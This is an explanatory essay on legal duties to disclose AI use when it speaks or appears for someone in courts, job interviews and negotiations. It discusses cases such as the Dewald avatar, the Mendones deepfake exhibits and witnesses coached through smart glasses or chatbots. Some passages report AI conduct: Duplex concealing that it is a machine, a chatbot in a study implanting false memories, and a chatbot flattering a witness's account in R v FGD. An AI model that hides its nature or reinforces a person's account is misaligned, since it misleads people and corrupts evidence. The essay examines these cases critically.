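# When people must disclose that an AI speaks or appears for them in courts, hearings, interviews and negotiations

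## What it means for an AI to speak or appear for someone

AI-mediated self-presentation is the use of artificial intelligence to produce, alter or deliver the words, voice or image by which a person presents themselves to others. Examples include a man who has lost his speech and types sentences for his phone to read aloud, and a lawyer who reads a chatbot's answers to a judge. Many people object to the lawyer's use of AI but almost nobody would object to the man's, so it is hard to write a single disclosure rule for both.

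Academic study of the subject predates today's chatbots. *AI-Mediated Communication*, by Hancock, Naaman and Levy, gave the field its usual definition: communication between people in which a computational agent modifies, augments or generates messages on behalf of one of them. This excludes a conversation with Siri, which represents nobody, but includes both a corrected typo and a wholly invented speech. The paper suggested sorting cases by how much the system changes the message and how far it acts without the sender's supervision. For courts, interviews and negotiations, it is more useful to ask what exactly the AI contributes.

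### Four degrees of involvement

In **conversion**, the AI changes only the form of a message that the person composed. An everyday example is text-to-speech, in which software reads the person's own words aloud.

**Polishing** goes a step further by changing the wording but leaving the substance to the person. Stanford HAI's *When AI Writes Your Email* gives job applications and dating profiles as examples. Changing the wording can also change the substance. Hancock and colleagues describe a browser extension, Just Not Sorry, that flags phrases such as "I think" in a draft email because they weaken the message. Deleting "I think" from a note to a manager is a matter of style, but a witness who changes "I think the car was blue" to "the car was blue" has given different evidence.

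**Live assistance** means that the AI supplies content during the event and the person repeats or adapts it. For example, software might listen to each question in a video interview and display an answer in a second window on the candidate's screen. The candidate still appears on camera and speaks, but the ideas may come from the software.

In **substitution**, an AI avatar or agent speaks or appears in the person's place. Google demonstrated this in 2018 with its assistant Duplex, which phoned to make an appointment, said "um" and "mm-hmm", and did not identify itself as a machine. In a New York appeal, a litigant played the judges an AI-generated video of an invented man arguing the litigant's case (Neumeister, 2025, *A man who used an AI avatar in court*).

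These degrees do not run in order from harmless to serious. An avatar may recite a script that its user wrote alone, while a person in plain view of the judge may be reading out a machine's argument word for word. *The Fabricated Front* (Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra, 2026) applies the sociologist Erving Goffman's distinction between three roles in speech to generative AI at work. Goffman separated the animator, who produces an utterance, from the author, who composes it, and the principal, whose position it establishes. When a press secretary reads a prepared statement, the press secretary is the animator, the speechwriters are the authors and the office is the principal. Text-to-speech software does part of the animator's job, while polishing and live assistance do some or all of the author's. An avatar is an animator and may also be an author. The human remains the principal throughout,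 or at least should, which makes it possible to hold someone responsible for what the machine produced.

Van Nuenen and colleagues add that a press secretary's podium and seal signal to the audience that speaker and author are different people. Ordinary conversation has no such signal, and listeners assume the two are the same. A disclosure rule is in effect an attempt to supply that signal.

*Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025), a study of group decisions, offers another way to divide the field, based on the route a message takes. A person may relay what an AI wrote or pass on selected AI views, and an AI may reword a person's message or collect and share the views of several people. Each pattern divides authorship differently. This classification suits a study of meetings but is less useful to a judge, who needs to know whether the evidence came from the witness.

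### What listeners rely on

How much any of this matters depends on what the listener is using the speech for.

A witness of fact testifies to what they saw, heard or did. The witness first swears or affirms that they will tell the truth, and so risks prosecution for perjury. They then speak from memory, and the opposing lawyer cross-examines them, asking pointed questions, usually without warning, to expose gaps, bias and contradictions. The judge or jury also watches the witness's demeanour, which includes tone, hesitation and facial expression. This is probably the weakest safeguard, since psychologists have found that people spot lies from demeanour only slightly better than chance. Cross-examination is a stronger one, because a false story is hard to keep consistent under unforeseen questions, but it tests the witness only if the answers are the witness's own. The law firm Ashurst's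 *The wrong type of legal spectacles* describes an English judge who rejected a man's evidence entirely after finding that he had been coached through smart glasses during cross-examination. The same objection applies whether a person or a program does the coaching. English rules apply a similar principle to written witness statements, which must be in the witness's "own words" so far as practicable.

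Courts care about who has permission to speak and who answers for what is said, not whether an advocate speaks from memory or wrote the argument. According to Child Law Advice's *Litigants in person*, a right of audience allows someone to appear before the judge, address the court, and call and cross-examine witnesses. People may argue their own cases without a lawyer, but in England it is a crime to exercise a right of audience for someone else without authorisation. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's 2010 *Practice Guidance* justifies this restriction on the grounds that an advocate must ordinarily have proper training, be subject to professional discipline and insurance requirements, and owe an overriding duty to the court. No AI system meets any of these conditions.

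The same guidance governs the McKenzie friend, a layperson who sits beside a self-represented litigant and is the closest human precedent for live AI assistance. The friend may take notes and quietly advise on any aspect of the case, but the judge may end the arrangement if the friend is using the litigant "as a puppet". English courts have long allowed this quiet help but treated speaking for the litigant as an exception that needs permission. Judges sometimes grant it, for instance when ill health prevents the litigant from addressing the court and the litigant cannot afford a lawyer.

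An advocate must also be honest with the court. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil justice in England and Wales, explains in *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026) that English lawyers must not mislead the court or advance points they cannot properly argue. Self-represented litigants must not knowingly mislead the court either, but judges know they cannot rely on a layperson's legal submissions as much as on a lawyer's.

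A job interview has no oath and few formal rules. The employer hears a candidate answer a few questions and infers how the candidate would do the job. Live AI assistance makes that inference less reliable unless the job comes with the same assistance, as many jobs now do. The problem is probably worst with weaker candidates. Van Nuenen and colleagues cite workplace research in which generative AI raised productivity most among less experienced and lower-performing workers, and these are the people whose unaided ability an employer most wants to see.

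In a negotiation, each side expects the other to be strategic. A seller may hide the lowest price she would take, but she is not allowed to say that a twenty-year-old roof is new. A lawyer who knowingly misstates a material fact on a client's behalf risks professional discipline and a fraud claim. Each side relies on the other's factual claims being true and on the speaker having authority to make a deal, and much less on the speaker's eloquence being natural. Hancock and colleagues suspected, for roughly this reason, that people would object less to AI help in business exchanges than between romantic partners.

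### The parts of a disclosure duty

A workable rule on disclosing AI use has to settle several questions, such as who must disclose, to whom and in how much detail. A May 2025 order by José Arteaga, a magistrate judge in Pennsylvania, settles most of them for written filings. Any lawyer or self-represented party who uses generative AI to prepare a filing in one of his cases must disclose this to the court in connection with that filing. They must also identify precisely which portions contain generated content, name the tool, explain how they used it, and certify that every citation is accurate. Failing to disclose can lead to a fine, a referral to the state bar or any other sanction the court thinks fit.

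The Civil Justice Council's survey shows that other courts have made different choices on nearly every point. In the federal court for northern Texas, a brief prepared with generative AI must carry a notice on its first page, but the filer has to identify which parts used AI only if the judge directs it. In New South Wales, an affidavit or witness statement must include a declaration that AI did not generate its content. In Singapore, court users do not have to volunteer that they used AI, though a court may ask them to declare that they followed its guidance.

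A disclosure rule also needs a threshold of AI involvement below which nobody has to disclose anything. Hancock and colleagues thought it absurd to require a declaration that software had auto-corrected a message, whereas a notice of machine translation helps the reader, who might otherwise blame the writer for the software's mistakes. The Civil Justice Council excluded what it called "administrative uses", including spelling correction, transcription and accessibility software. That exempts most conversion and the lightest polishing.

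The right threshold depends on the speaker's role. In its consultation, the council proposed that lawyers declare that AI had not been used to generate the content of a trial witness statement. Ashurst notes that the forbidden alterations included "rephrasing" the evidence. For legal argument, the council proposed no declaration, provided that a named lawyer took responsibility for the document. Legal Futures reported in *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026) that the final version, published in October, kept this division, with witnesses of fact declaring that no AI tool had "generated or influenced" the substance of their statements. Polishing text with AI would therefore be unremarkable in a lawyer's argument but a possible defect in a witness's account. These are recommendations, and the rule committee has yet to draft the practice direction.

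All these rules concern documents, so the notice can be submitted with the document. The right time to disclose is less clear for speech. A candidate could tell the employer before the interview, at its start, or when the software supplies an answer, but only an early warning gives the employer a chance to object or change the format.

It also matters who receives the disclosure. Van Nuenen and colleagues analysed 1,250 short interviews about AI at work and found that people resisted concealment far more on some issues than on others. When the issue was whose voice a text carried or who could stand behind it, the researchers counted 464 instances of people creating or allowing concealment and 344 of people resisting it. When the issue was effort, attention or uncertainty, the counts were 822 and 50. They conclude that people required to tell everyone everything would produce compliant statements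 and keep concealing, and that organisations should decide which kinds of human involvement must stay open to inspection, and by whom. The interviewees were crowdworkers talking about office life, where the penalty for silence is usually mild, so the finding may not apply well to a court that can fine people.

### Volunteering and answering

A speaker with a duty to volunteer must raise the matter unprompted, while a speaker with a duty to answer need only tell the truth when asked. The McKenzie friend rules impose a duty to volunteer, since the litigant should tell the judge as soon as possible who the helper will be. English guidance to judges is closer to a duty to answer, because lawyers who use AI responsibly ordinarily have no reason to mention it, and a judge who suspects that a self-represented litigant has used a chatbot may ask.

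A duty to volunteer that one is using AI and a duty to answer when asked can lead to very different results, as a hearing in Illinois in November 2026 shows. According to *Lawyer Caught Reading AI Answers Off His Phone* (Wilkins, 2026), a lawyer who kept typing on his phone first told the judge that he was "just writing notes" into a system that pulled up his record. When the judge asked directly whether he was using AI, he readily said yes. Under a duty to volunteer, he would have been in breach from the first answer he read out. If he only had a duty to answer, he answered the direct question truthfully, and the difficulty is his earlier explanation, which left out what the judge most wanted to know.

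The oath, the lawyer's duty of candour and the law of fraud already impose something like the duty to answer in most of these settings. This duty places little burden on honest speakers, but it protects only listeners who think to ask, and they have less reason to ask as synthetic speech improves. A duty to disclose without being asked also protects listeners who suspect nothing, but it burdens everyone who had nothing to hide.

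### Four positions

People who have thought about these rules tend towards one of four views:

- **Always disclose:** anyone who uses AI to produce, alter or deliver what they present to others should say so, and the listener can decide what it is worth.
- **Prohibit some uses outright:** certain uses defeat the purpose of the occasion, and admitting to them does not repair the damage.
- **Hold the speaker responsible instead:** a person should answer fully for whatever they say, and the tools they used to prepare it are their own affair.
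- **Treat AI as a communication aid:** for a person who needs it to take part, AI belongs with hearing aids and interpreters, and accommodation law should govern it.

Much of the disagreement is about whether disclosure informs listeners or prejudices them. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) summarises experiments in which disclosed AI involvement lowered trust in the sender, because recipients read it as a sign of low effort and insincerity. A duty to disclose punishes people for honesty if careful and careless users lose trust alike, but it gives listeners useful information if the loss falls mostly on speakers who have stopped thinking.

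The positions also differ on whether holding people responsible for what an AI says for them can replace disclosure. Responsibility has some force against a lawyer, who could lose a licence, but less against a self-represented litigant or a job candidate, who may have no regulator and little to lose. It does not help a cross-examiner who needs to hear the witness's own recollection.

A rule against using AI in court can cover people it was not aimed at. *Federal judge says no to lawyers using chatbots in courtroom* (Davis, 2026) reports that after the Illinois hearing, Judge Nancy Rosenstengel imposed no sanction but changed her courtroom guidelines. Her target was a lawyer who, in her words, was "almost entirely dependent" on AI to address the court, though he maintains that he used it responsibly. Under the new guideline, lawyers and self-represented litigants may "under no circumstances"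 use AI when presenting argument or during trial. Read literally, the ban would also silence a litigant who cannot speak and uses an AI-generated voice to read out sentences he typed himself.

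## The case for always disclosing

A duty to disclose would treat that litigant better than a ban does. He would tell the judge that software reads out the sentences he types, and then make his argument. Much of the appeal of a universal disclosure rule is that it silences nobody and requires the same short statement from everyone who uses AI.

The argument for always disclosing starts from listeners' usual assumption that speakers choose their own words. A judge relies on it when making allowances for a nervous layperson, and an employer relies on it when hiring the candidate who seemed quick. A speaker who knows the assumption is wrong and doesn't say so benefits from a false belief, even if everything they say is true.

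A person can knowingly encourage a false belief without wronging anyone. In his lectures on ethics, Kant argued that a man who packs his luggage to make onlookers think he is leaving on a journey has not lied to them, because they had no right to expect his packing to express his intentions. That excuse is hard to apply in a courtroom, because judges are entitled to know who is addressing them. An employer interviewing a candidate to assess them has a similar but weaker claim.

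Disclosure also lets the listener decide how to respond. A judge who knows that software is supplying a lawyer's answers can ask a question that the software did not anticipate, tell the lawyer to put the phone away, or decide that it doesn't matter. The speaker only has to add one sentence, but may lose some of the listener's trust. Defenders of disclosure reply that if listeners would think less of a speech for being machine-made, the speaker should not make that judgement for them. As it stands, this reply is too broad. It would also require a job candidate to disclose a pregnancy because the employer would mind, yet the law often protects the candidate's silence. The reply works only where AI use bears on something that the listener may properly assess.

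The best argument for always disclosing is that speakers are bad judges of when disclosure matters. They don't know what the listener is relying on, and it is in their interest to conclude that it isn't the AI's part. A rule with no exceptions takes that decision away from them. The man who brought an avatar to a New York appeal court seems to have misjudged whether disclosure mattered.

### Jerome Dewald's avatar

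Jerome Dewald, a 74-year-old entrepreneur, was suing a former employer without a lawyer. Before his appeal was argued, the court granted his request to play a prerecorded video. According to Above the Law's *Appellant Sends AI Avatar To Oral Argument… Judges Are NOT Pleased* (2025), the judges heard his case out of turn so that staff could set up the equipment.

On March 26, 2025, Justice Sallie Manzanet-Daniels announced the video, and a smiling man in a collared shirt and sweater appeared on the courtroom screen. The man was not real, and he looked decades younger than Dewald. He began by telling the five judges that he came before them as "a humble pro se", meaning a litigant without a lawyer, although that described only Dewald.

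Manzanet-Daniels stopped the video within seconds and asked whether this was counsel for the case. Dewald answered that he had generated it and that it was not a real person. "It would have been nice to know that when you made your application," she said, as Neumeister reported. She said she did not appreciate being misled, and had someone turn the video off. She then gave Dewald five minutes to argue in person. He stammered, paused often and read from his phone, according to the New York Times account carried in Deccan Herald's *Man employs AI avatar in legal appeal, and judge isn't amused*.

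Dewald said he had stumbled over his words in earlier proceedings and thought an avatar would present the argument better. He had meant to use a digital copy of himself, but had technical problems and used an invented man instead. He apologized to the judges in a letter, saying he had "inadvertently misled" them and had never intended to deceive. He also conceded that "proper disclosure and transparency must always take precedence".

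Some reports add a medical reason. Tangermann wrote in *Judge Goes Ballistic When Man Shows AI-Generated Video in Court* that Dewald had told the court that throat cancer some 25 years earlier left him unable to address it directly. Gizmodo's *Pro Tip* attributes the medical history to Dewald's account to The Register, and says that he asked to submit a video because continuous speaking was hard for him. None of the press accounts quotes the application, and Neumeister's report for the Associated Press mentions only mumbling and stumbling. But the judge's words suggest that Dewald had raised something of the kind. She said that he had spoken before the court in the past and had talked with her clerk's staff for more than half an hour, and that either he had "an ailment" that prevented him from articulating or he did not.

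That is a false choice, since someone can hold a half-hour conversation, with its pauses and turns, and still struggle to speak continuously. The judge did have a reason to be suspicious, because Dewald ran a startup, Pro Se Pro, that aimed to help people represent themselves with AI tools. She told him not to use her courtroom "as a launch for your business". Her suspicion was probably unfounded, or at least overstated, since Gizmodo reports that the startup had stalled for lack of money and that the avatar was a stock figure named Jim, made with a free trial of another company's product.

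If Dewald had said in his application that the speaker in the video would be a computer-generated man presenting his argument, the court might have refused, asked him to record himself in short takes or rely on his written brief, or asked about his throat. It might also have agreed. Arizona's Supreme Court had begun using two AI avatars that same month to summarise its rulings for the public, and a trial judge in the state soon accepted an openly labelled AI video of a dead man in *State v. Horcasitas*. Whatever the court decided, nobody would have mistaken Jim for a lawyer, and Dewald and the court would have discussed his speech in correspondence rather than on camera.

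If Dewald had disclosed the avatar, the court might have refused to allow it, which is a reason to require disclosure. The court permitted a video on the natural understanding that it would show Dewald himself. Permission based on that misunderstanding is not worth much, and disclosure would have let the court give real consent.

Disclosing the avatar would not have changed the result. Three weeks later the same five judges unanimously ruled against Jerome Dewald, with costs. *Dewald v Massachusetts Mut. Ins. Co* (New York Appellate Division, First Department, 2025) held that he had electronically signed a contract containing an arbitration clause and so had to take the dispute to a private arbitrator. The judges relied on the signature page and his own emails, and did not mention the avatar. The state's highest court refused him leave to appeal in December (*Jerome W. Dewald v Massachusetts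 Mut. Ins. Co*, New York Court of Appeals, 2025). An appeal on a point like this depends on documents, so the identity of the speaker on the screen had little bearing on whether the judges decided correctly. What Dewald did wrong was break the judges' trust and the terms of the permission they had given him.

Dewald's mistake was also easy to make. Daniel Shin, who studies court technology at William & Mary Law School, told Neumeister that unrepresented people who ask to address a court usually get no instructions about synthetic video. A question on the application form about whether any speaker in the recording is synthetic would have caught the problem without relying on Dewald to notice it.

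### Synthetic testimony in Mendones

Who is speaking matters far more when the speaker is a witness. In March 2025, Ariel and Maridol Mendones, two self-represented plaintiffs in the California civil case *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, asked for summary judgment, a ruling in their favour without a trial. Their exhibits included videos of a woman they identified as a witness, Geri Haas.

Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed that the face in two of the videos barely moved and that the footage looped. She could compare them with a recording in another exhibit that appeared to show the real Haas. eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025) quotes her findings that the accent, pauses, gestures and choice of words differed between the recordings, and that the mouth did not match the speech in the suspect ones. A photograph supposedly taken by a doorbell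 camera showed a man in colour against a black-and-white background.

At a hearing in June, Maridol Mendones said that some of the witnesses in the suspect exhibits were dead or unreachable. Judge Kolakowski then ordered the plaintiffs to answer questions under oath. Maridol Mendones declared that AI had played a part in the videos, but blamed Haas for supplying the testimony in that form. Kolakowski did not believe her. The file's metadata, which records how a file was made, showed an iPhone 6 Plus, and the judge noted that Apple's own AI features require a much newer phone.

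Michael Berman, who quotes the order at length, compares this reasoning to an earlier case in which an expert showed that a text message was fake because the phone could not have displayed its emoji. The inference about the phone is weaker than it looks, because many AI video tools don't rely on Apple technology and the judge herself suspected that someone had added metadata to the files later. The comparison with the genuine recording is much better evidence and would support her finding without the phone inference.

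She thought a fine would be too lenient. Excluding the fake exhibits would leave in any that she had failed to spot, so she called that remedy "effectively toothless". She thought referring the plaintiffs to prosecutors would be too severe and not remedial enough. She chose a terminating sanction, which ended the lawsuit and barred the plaintiffs from bringing it again. They contested her tentative ruling but did not attend the hearing on September 9, 2025, where she confirmed it. Futurism reports that they later asked her to reconsider, arguing that she had not proved the video was AI-generated, and that she refused on November 6.

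*Mendones* is weaker support for mandatory disclosure than it may seem, because a disclosure rule would not have stopped anyone who set out to fabricate a witness. People who forge evidence are already breaking more serious rules. The case for mandatory disclosure therefore has to rest on how the rule affects everyone else.

A duty to disclose separates the honest user of an unusual method from the forger. If Haas really had given an account and used AI to put it on video, labeling the video in March would have left the plaintiffs with a weak exhibit, but they would probably have kept their lawsuit. The duty also reduces what a court has to find. Kolakowski had to find that the plaintiffs intentionally submitted false testimony. Under a duty to disclose, it would be enough to find that the video was synthetic and that nobody had said so when filing it.

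The second advantage grows as fakes improve. The party who files a video usually knows how it was made, or can find out far more easily than a judge can. Kolakowski remained suspicious of other exhibits but wrote that she lacked "the time, funding, or technical expertise" to investigate them. In *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts*, Heaton, Cleary and Navin show how little a judge can now expect to notice. Heaton's organisation, CivAI, used a popular consumer model to remake the Mendones video as a far more plausible fake. Detection software, they add, does well on clean test data but fails badly on real examples, sometimes after nothing more than a filter has been applied. In Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts*, Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana appeal judge, calls the case "a warning shot" because the forgery was crude enough to see.

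But if courts can't detect synthetic video, they can't easily catch people who fail to disclose it. Mainly honest people would then comply, and a judge might start to assume that unlabelled video is genuine. Heaton and colleagues also describe the opposite danger, in which lawyers dismiss authentic recordings as deepfakes. Labelling synthetic material doesn't help someone whose real recording nobody believes, so courts need some way of checking a recording's origin as well as a disclosure rule.

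### Laws that already require a label

Several legislatures have accepted that people should know when they are dealing with a machine. Their laws give that principle some support, but most would not have covered Dewald's avatar, and they are even less suited to a job candidate's software.

California passed the first American law of this kind, which took effect on July 1, 2019, according to Perkins Coie's *I Am Robot*. The operative wording is unchanged in Counsel Stack's 2026 version of the *Cal. Business and Professions Code*. The law forbids using a bot to communicate online with someone in California with intent to mislead them about its artificial identity, but only if the user also means to deceive them about the content of the communication in order to encourage a sale or purchase or to influence a vote. Anyone who discloses the bot is not liable. The disclosure must be clear, conspicuous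 and reasonably designed to inform, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*.

The definitions, set out in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17940*, narrow the law further. A bot is an automated online account whose actions or posts are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person". The statute would not have covered Dewald even in California, because his video was a recording played on a courtroom screen and he was not selling anything to the judges. A candidate who speaks through a synthetic voice, or reads answers from a second window, is still a person operating an account, and a private video call is probably not a "public-facing" site or application. The law comes closest to covering an autonomous agent that negotiates on a public marketplace while posing as human, and only if the deception extends to the content of what it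 communicates. A bill to amend the law, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), stalled in committee in August 2025.

Two newer California laws put the duty on companies. The AI Transparency Act requires large providers of generative AI to build disclosures into synthetic images, video and audio. Mayer Brown's *New Obligations Under the California AI Transparency Act and Companion Chatbot Law* (2025) explains that an amendment moved the deadline to August 2, 2026, and added duties for large platforms and makers of cameras and other recording devices. The provider must embed a hidden disclosure that software can read, but only has to offer users the option of a visible label. A litigant could therefore decline the label and play the video to a judge who has no reason to run it through a detector.

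California's companion chatbot law drops the intent requirement. According to the law firm O'Melveny, an operator must give notice whenever a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human. That test would have covered Jim, whom an experienced judge took for a possible lawyer. But the law applies only to chatbots capable of meeting a user's social needs, and it excludes those used only for customer service or business.

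Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, in force since May 2024 and narrowed by amendments a year later, requires a business that uses generative AI to deal with consumers to say so when a consumer clearly asks. People in licensed occupations must disclose it without being asked, but only in high-risk interactions, such as those in which the AI collects sensitive data or gives legal, financial or medical advice that someone might rely on for an important decision. A business or professional is protected if the AI identifies itself as AI at the outset and throughout. Because the duty protects customers and clients, a Utah lawyer might have to tell a client that a chatbot is answering the client's questions, but the Act would not require the lawyer to disclose AI use to a judge. The Act does not cover litigants or job candidates, because they are not supplying anything to consumers. It also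 defines generative AI by its unscripted output, which would exclude an avatar that recites a fixed text.

The European Union's AI Act goes furthest. Article 50, which the Act made applicable from August 2, 2026, imposes several separate duties:

- Providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person.
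- Providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable way. They need not do so for tools that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially change what the user put in. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market more time to comply.
- Deployers, meaning those who use a system under their own authority, must disclose deepfakes. Evidently artistic or satirical work needs only a notice that does not spoil it, and there is an exception for uses that the law authorises in fighting crime.

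People must receive this information clearly and no later than their first exposure to the system or content.

Two definitions limit when the duty on deployers would apply to an avatar in a European courtroom. A deepfake must resemble an existing person, object, place or event and falsely appear authentic. The digital copy of himself that Dewald first wanted would plainly qualify, but an invented face may not resemble any existing person. The Act would thus apply more readily to the copy, even though it would have misled the judges less than the invented face did. The definition of a deployer also excludes anyone using AI in a "personal non-professional activity", which probably describes a person arguing his own case. A lawyer who played the same video for a client would be a deployer, and Dewald might be one too if Manzanet-Daniels was right that he was promoting his business.

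The same definitions determine whether a job candidate must disclose the use of AI. A clone of the candidate's own voice could count as a deepfake because it imitates a real person, but a generic synthetic voice probably could not. In either case, the candidate may be able to rely on the exemption for personal use, though it will be unclear whether applying for a job is a "non-professional activity" until a court rules on it. The disclosure rules do not cover live assistance. The software interacts with the candidate, who knows it is AI, and the interviewer hears the candidate's natural voice, so there is no synthetic face or sound to label.

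This gap is serious because live assistance may mislead an interviewer more than a synthetic voice does. Legislators wrote these statutes for machines that pose as people, and the statutes work badly when a real person passes on a machine's words. A court or employer that wants to know about live assistance has to require its disclosure in its own rules.

### Ghostwriters and speech coaches

The usual objection to requiring disclosure in every case is that people have always had help. Politicians read speeches that others wrote, executives hire coaches, and applicants ask friends to review their answers. They don't begin by naming these helpers, so it seems arbitrary to make them do so only when the helper is a machine.

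One reason presidents need not disclose their speechwriters is that audiences already know that presidents, like press secretaries, read out other people's words. But this depends on custom, which can change. If everyone comes to assume that cover letters are polished by AI, not mentioning it will mislead nobody, and by the disclosure position's own reasoning the duty to disclose should end. Defenders of always disclosing have no good reply to this, except to insist on telling people what they already believe.

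A better answer is that a speech coach's help ends before the interview, while live AI assistance continues during it. A coached candidate must answer unexpected questions alone, using skills they will still have on the first day of work. When software supplies the answers, an employer who asks an unexpected question to see how the candidate thinks learns about the software instead. Few people would call it coaching if a friend whispered answers through an earpiece, and few candidates would expect an employer not to mind finding out.

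Some courts also require disclosure of human help. American courts have debated for decades whether lawyers may secretly write documents for litigants who represent themselves. Judges often read these litigants' papers generously, so a litigant with a hidden lawyer receives leniency meant for people without one. In *Duran v. Carris* (2001), the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit held that a lawyer who ghostwrites an appeal brief must sign it. The American Bar Association took the opposite view in a 2007 formal opinion, reasoning that undisclosed help with a document does not matter to the merits of the case and is not dishonest.

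Both sides of that argument ask whether the hidden help gives the court a false belief that affects what it does, not whether the document sounds better than the litigant could have made it. The same test works for AI. A self-represented litigant who uses a chatbot to tidy a written argument probably hasn't misled anyone about anything important, since the judge will check the law anyway. Dewald gave the judges a false belief about who was in front of them, and one of them stopped the hearing to ask about it.

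The objection that nobody declares a coach is weakest for testimony. English barristers may not rehearse or coach a witness on the evidence. American lawyers routinely prepare their witnesses, but the opposing lawyer can ask a witness about that preparation in front of the jury.

The ghostwriter objection does rule out a duty to always disclose. Requiring people to disclose every sentence an AI corrected would demand more of them than anyone demands of people with human helpers, and would mostly produce notices that listeners learn to skip. But the objection doesn't remove the duty to disclose live assistance or avatars that a listener could mistake for a person. In both cases, the listener is likely to be wrong about who is answering, and the speaker can correct the mistake in a sentence.

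## The case for prohibiting some uses even when disclosed

Disclosing that an AI is speaking corrects the listener's mistake, but it may not give the listener what they need. People who would ban some uses of AI outright think this is true of parts of a legal case. A court sometimes needs something that only one person can supply, such as a witness's memory, and an AI's answer doesn't supply it, even when accurately labeled.

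If software answers a question for a witness in cross-examination, the witness can disclose that, but nobody can infer from the software's answer what the witness would have said alone. Asking the question again doesn't help much, because it will no longer surprise the witness.

Defenders of disclosure can reply that a listener who knows about the AI is free to stop it or ignore what it produced. With an alert judge this is often true, and then disclosure and prohibition lead to the same result. The results can differ when the listener has already heard the AI's version and must disregard it. *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005) tested whether judges can do this by giving sitting judges invented cases, some of which contained information that the law told them to disregard. Judges who had seen a party's settlement demand, for instance, set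 damages differently from judges who had not. The judges did manage to ignore the results of a police search when deciding whether the police had good grounds for it. But if professionals often fail to disregard what they have heard, prohibiting the AI's use has an advantage over requiring its disclosure.

The case for prohibition depends on the claim that the occasion needs the person's own contribution. That claim is much more convincing for witnesses than for lawyers.

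### Answers through smart glasses

In January 2026, a London court tried a dispute over who owned Oneta, a small property company. Few documents survived from the time of the deals, and one side said the other's key agreements were forgeries, so the judge's decision depended largely on whom she believed. *UAB Business Enterprise & Anor v Oneta Limited & Ors* (High Court, 2026) describes what happened when Laimonas Jakstys, one of the claimants, gave evidence.

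The witness wore smart glasses when he entered the witness box at 1.30 p.m. He answered through an interpreter, pausing noticeably before his replies. After several questions, the opposing barrister, Sarah Walker, told the judge that she could hear interference coming from around him and asked whether he could take off his glasses. The interpreter, sitting beside him, could also hear the interference. Soon after he removed the glasses, his phone began broadcasting someone's voice from inside his jacket.

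Jakstys denied that he had been receiving answers and said he thought the voice was ChatGPT. His call log showed repeated calls that day to a contact saved as "abra kadabra", the last one three minutes before he was due to testify. He said the contact was a taxi driver. Later that week his barrister told the court that Jakstys said he had been robbed of both his phones. Judge Agnello found that the last call had stayed connected to the glasses while he testified and that someone had been coaching him. She did not need to decide who it was. She rejected all of his evidence.

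The ChatGPT explanation "lacks any credibility", she wrote, but it would hardly have helped him if it had been true. Even if Jakstys had disclosed at the start that a chatbot would suggest his answers, Walker's questions about a 2022 meeting would have been answered with the help of a chatbot that had no first-hand knowledge of it.

The case is still not a clean test of disclosed use, because Jakstys hid what he was doing and then lied about it. The judge also had other reasons to disbelieve him. She found that other people had prepared his witness statements, and he said he could not read English although he had signed several documents in English. If he had admitted at the first pause what he was doing, she would probably have disregarded a few answers and carried on. That would have been far better for him, but she would probably still have taken the glasses away.

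The speaker's identity mattered more here than in Dewald's appeal, which depended on a signed contract. A handwriting and document expert found "very strong evidence" that the agreement Jakstys's opponent relied on was not genuine. According to Solicitors Journal's *UAB Business Enterprise v Oneta Limited*, the judge nonetheless preferred the testimony of the witnesses who described making the agreement, and ruled that the opponent owned the company. Because testimony can outweigh forensic evidence, a court has good reason to insist that it is the witness's own.

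The same problem arises in American depositions, in which lawyers question a witness under oath before trial. A judge is usually not present, and many depositions take place by video, so a witness can easily keep a second window open. Federal rules require the questioning to proceed broadly as it would at trial. In *Hall v. Clifton Precision* (1993), a federal judge in Pennsylvania barred a lawyer from conferring privately with his client during the deposition, except about whether to claim a legal privilege. A witness who typed each question into ChatGPT and read out the reply would be getting the same kind of help from an AI.

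American law lets a witness consult something to refresh a failing memory. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 612, if a witness uses a document for this while testifying, the opposing side can inspect it and ask about it. So the law already relies on disclosure for memory aids. But the aid has to revive the witness's own memory, and the witness must then testify from that memory. An old diary entry can do this, whereas a chatbot that wasn't there can only suggest something plausible, which may feel like a memory even when the witness has remembered nothing.

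### Rehearsing with a chatbot

Witnesses can also receive this kind of suggestion before they get to court. *Witness Coaching 2.0* (Bristows, 2026) describes *R v FGD* (Court of Appeal, 2026) as the first appellate decision on AI-generated witness coaching in a criminal case. The complainant in an English rape trial was the only prosecution witness. After a day of cross-examination about where they had been on the evening in question, the complainant searched their cloud storage and brought screenshots to court. The defence asked for everything on the complainant's phone, and the download included two documents containing a summary of the complainant's account and 24 questions a defence lawyer was likely to ask, each with a suggested answer.

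When asked who had sent the documents, the complainant said they had "put stuff into AI" to prepare for court. The trial judge decided that this was coaching, that no remedy could undo it and that a fair trial had become impossible, so he halted the prosecution. The defence did not accept that AI had written the documents, but the appeal went ahead on the assumption that it had.

English law prohibits coaching witnesses, even when the coach knows nothing about the case. The leading decision, *R v Momodou* (2005), explains that a dishonest witness will quickly learn how to improve a story, and that an honest witness may shift the emphasis, perhaps without noticing, towards a version that seems more accurate or better remembered.

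The best argument for prohibition is that disclosure works only if speakers know what the AI changed. An honest witness who has rehearsed with a chatbot can say so and hand over the whole conversation, but the jury most needs to know which parts of the memory changed as a result, and the witness cannot say.

Some experimental evidence supports this worry. Proctor, in *AI witness coaching derails UK rape trial* (2026), cites a 2024 experiment by Samantha Chan and colleagues, who showed 200 people a security-camera video of a robbery and then asked some of them questions about it, a few of which were misleading. People questioned by a generative chatbot formed more than three times as many false memories as people who weren't questioned, and about 1.7 times as many as people who answered the same questions in a survey. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to agree with mistaken answers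 and reinforce them, so the result shows that a chatbot can distort memories, but not that ordinary chatbots usually do. But according to documents from the English trial, the AI gave a milder form of the same encouragement when it offered to set out the complainant's account "so that you can see how strong and consistent your account actually is".
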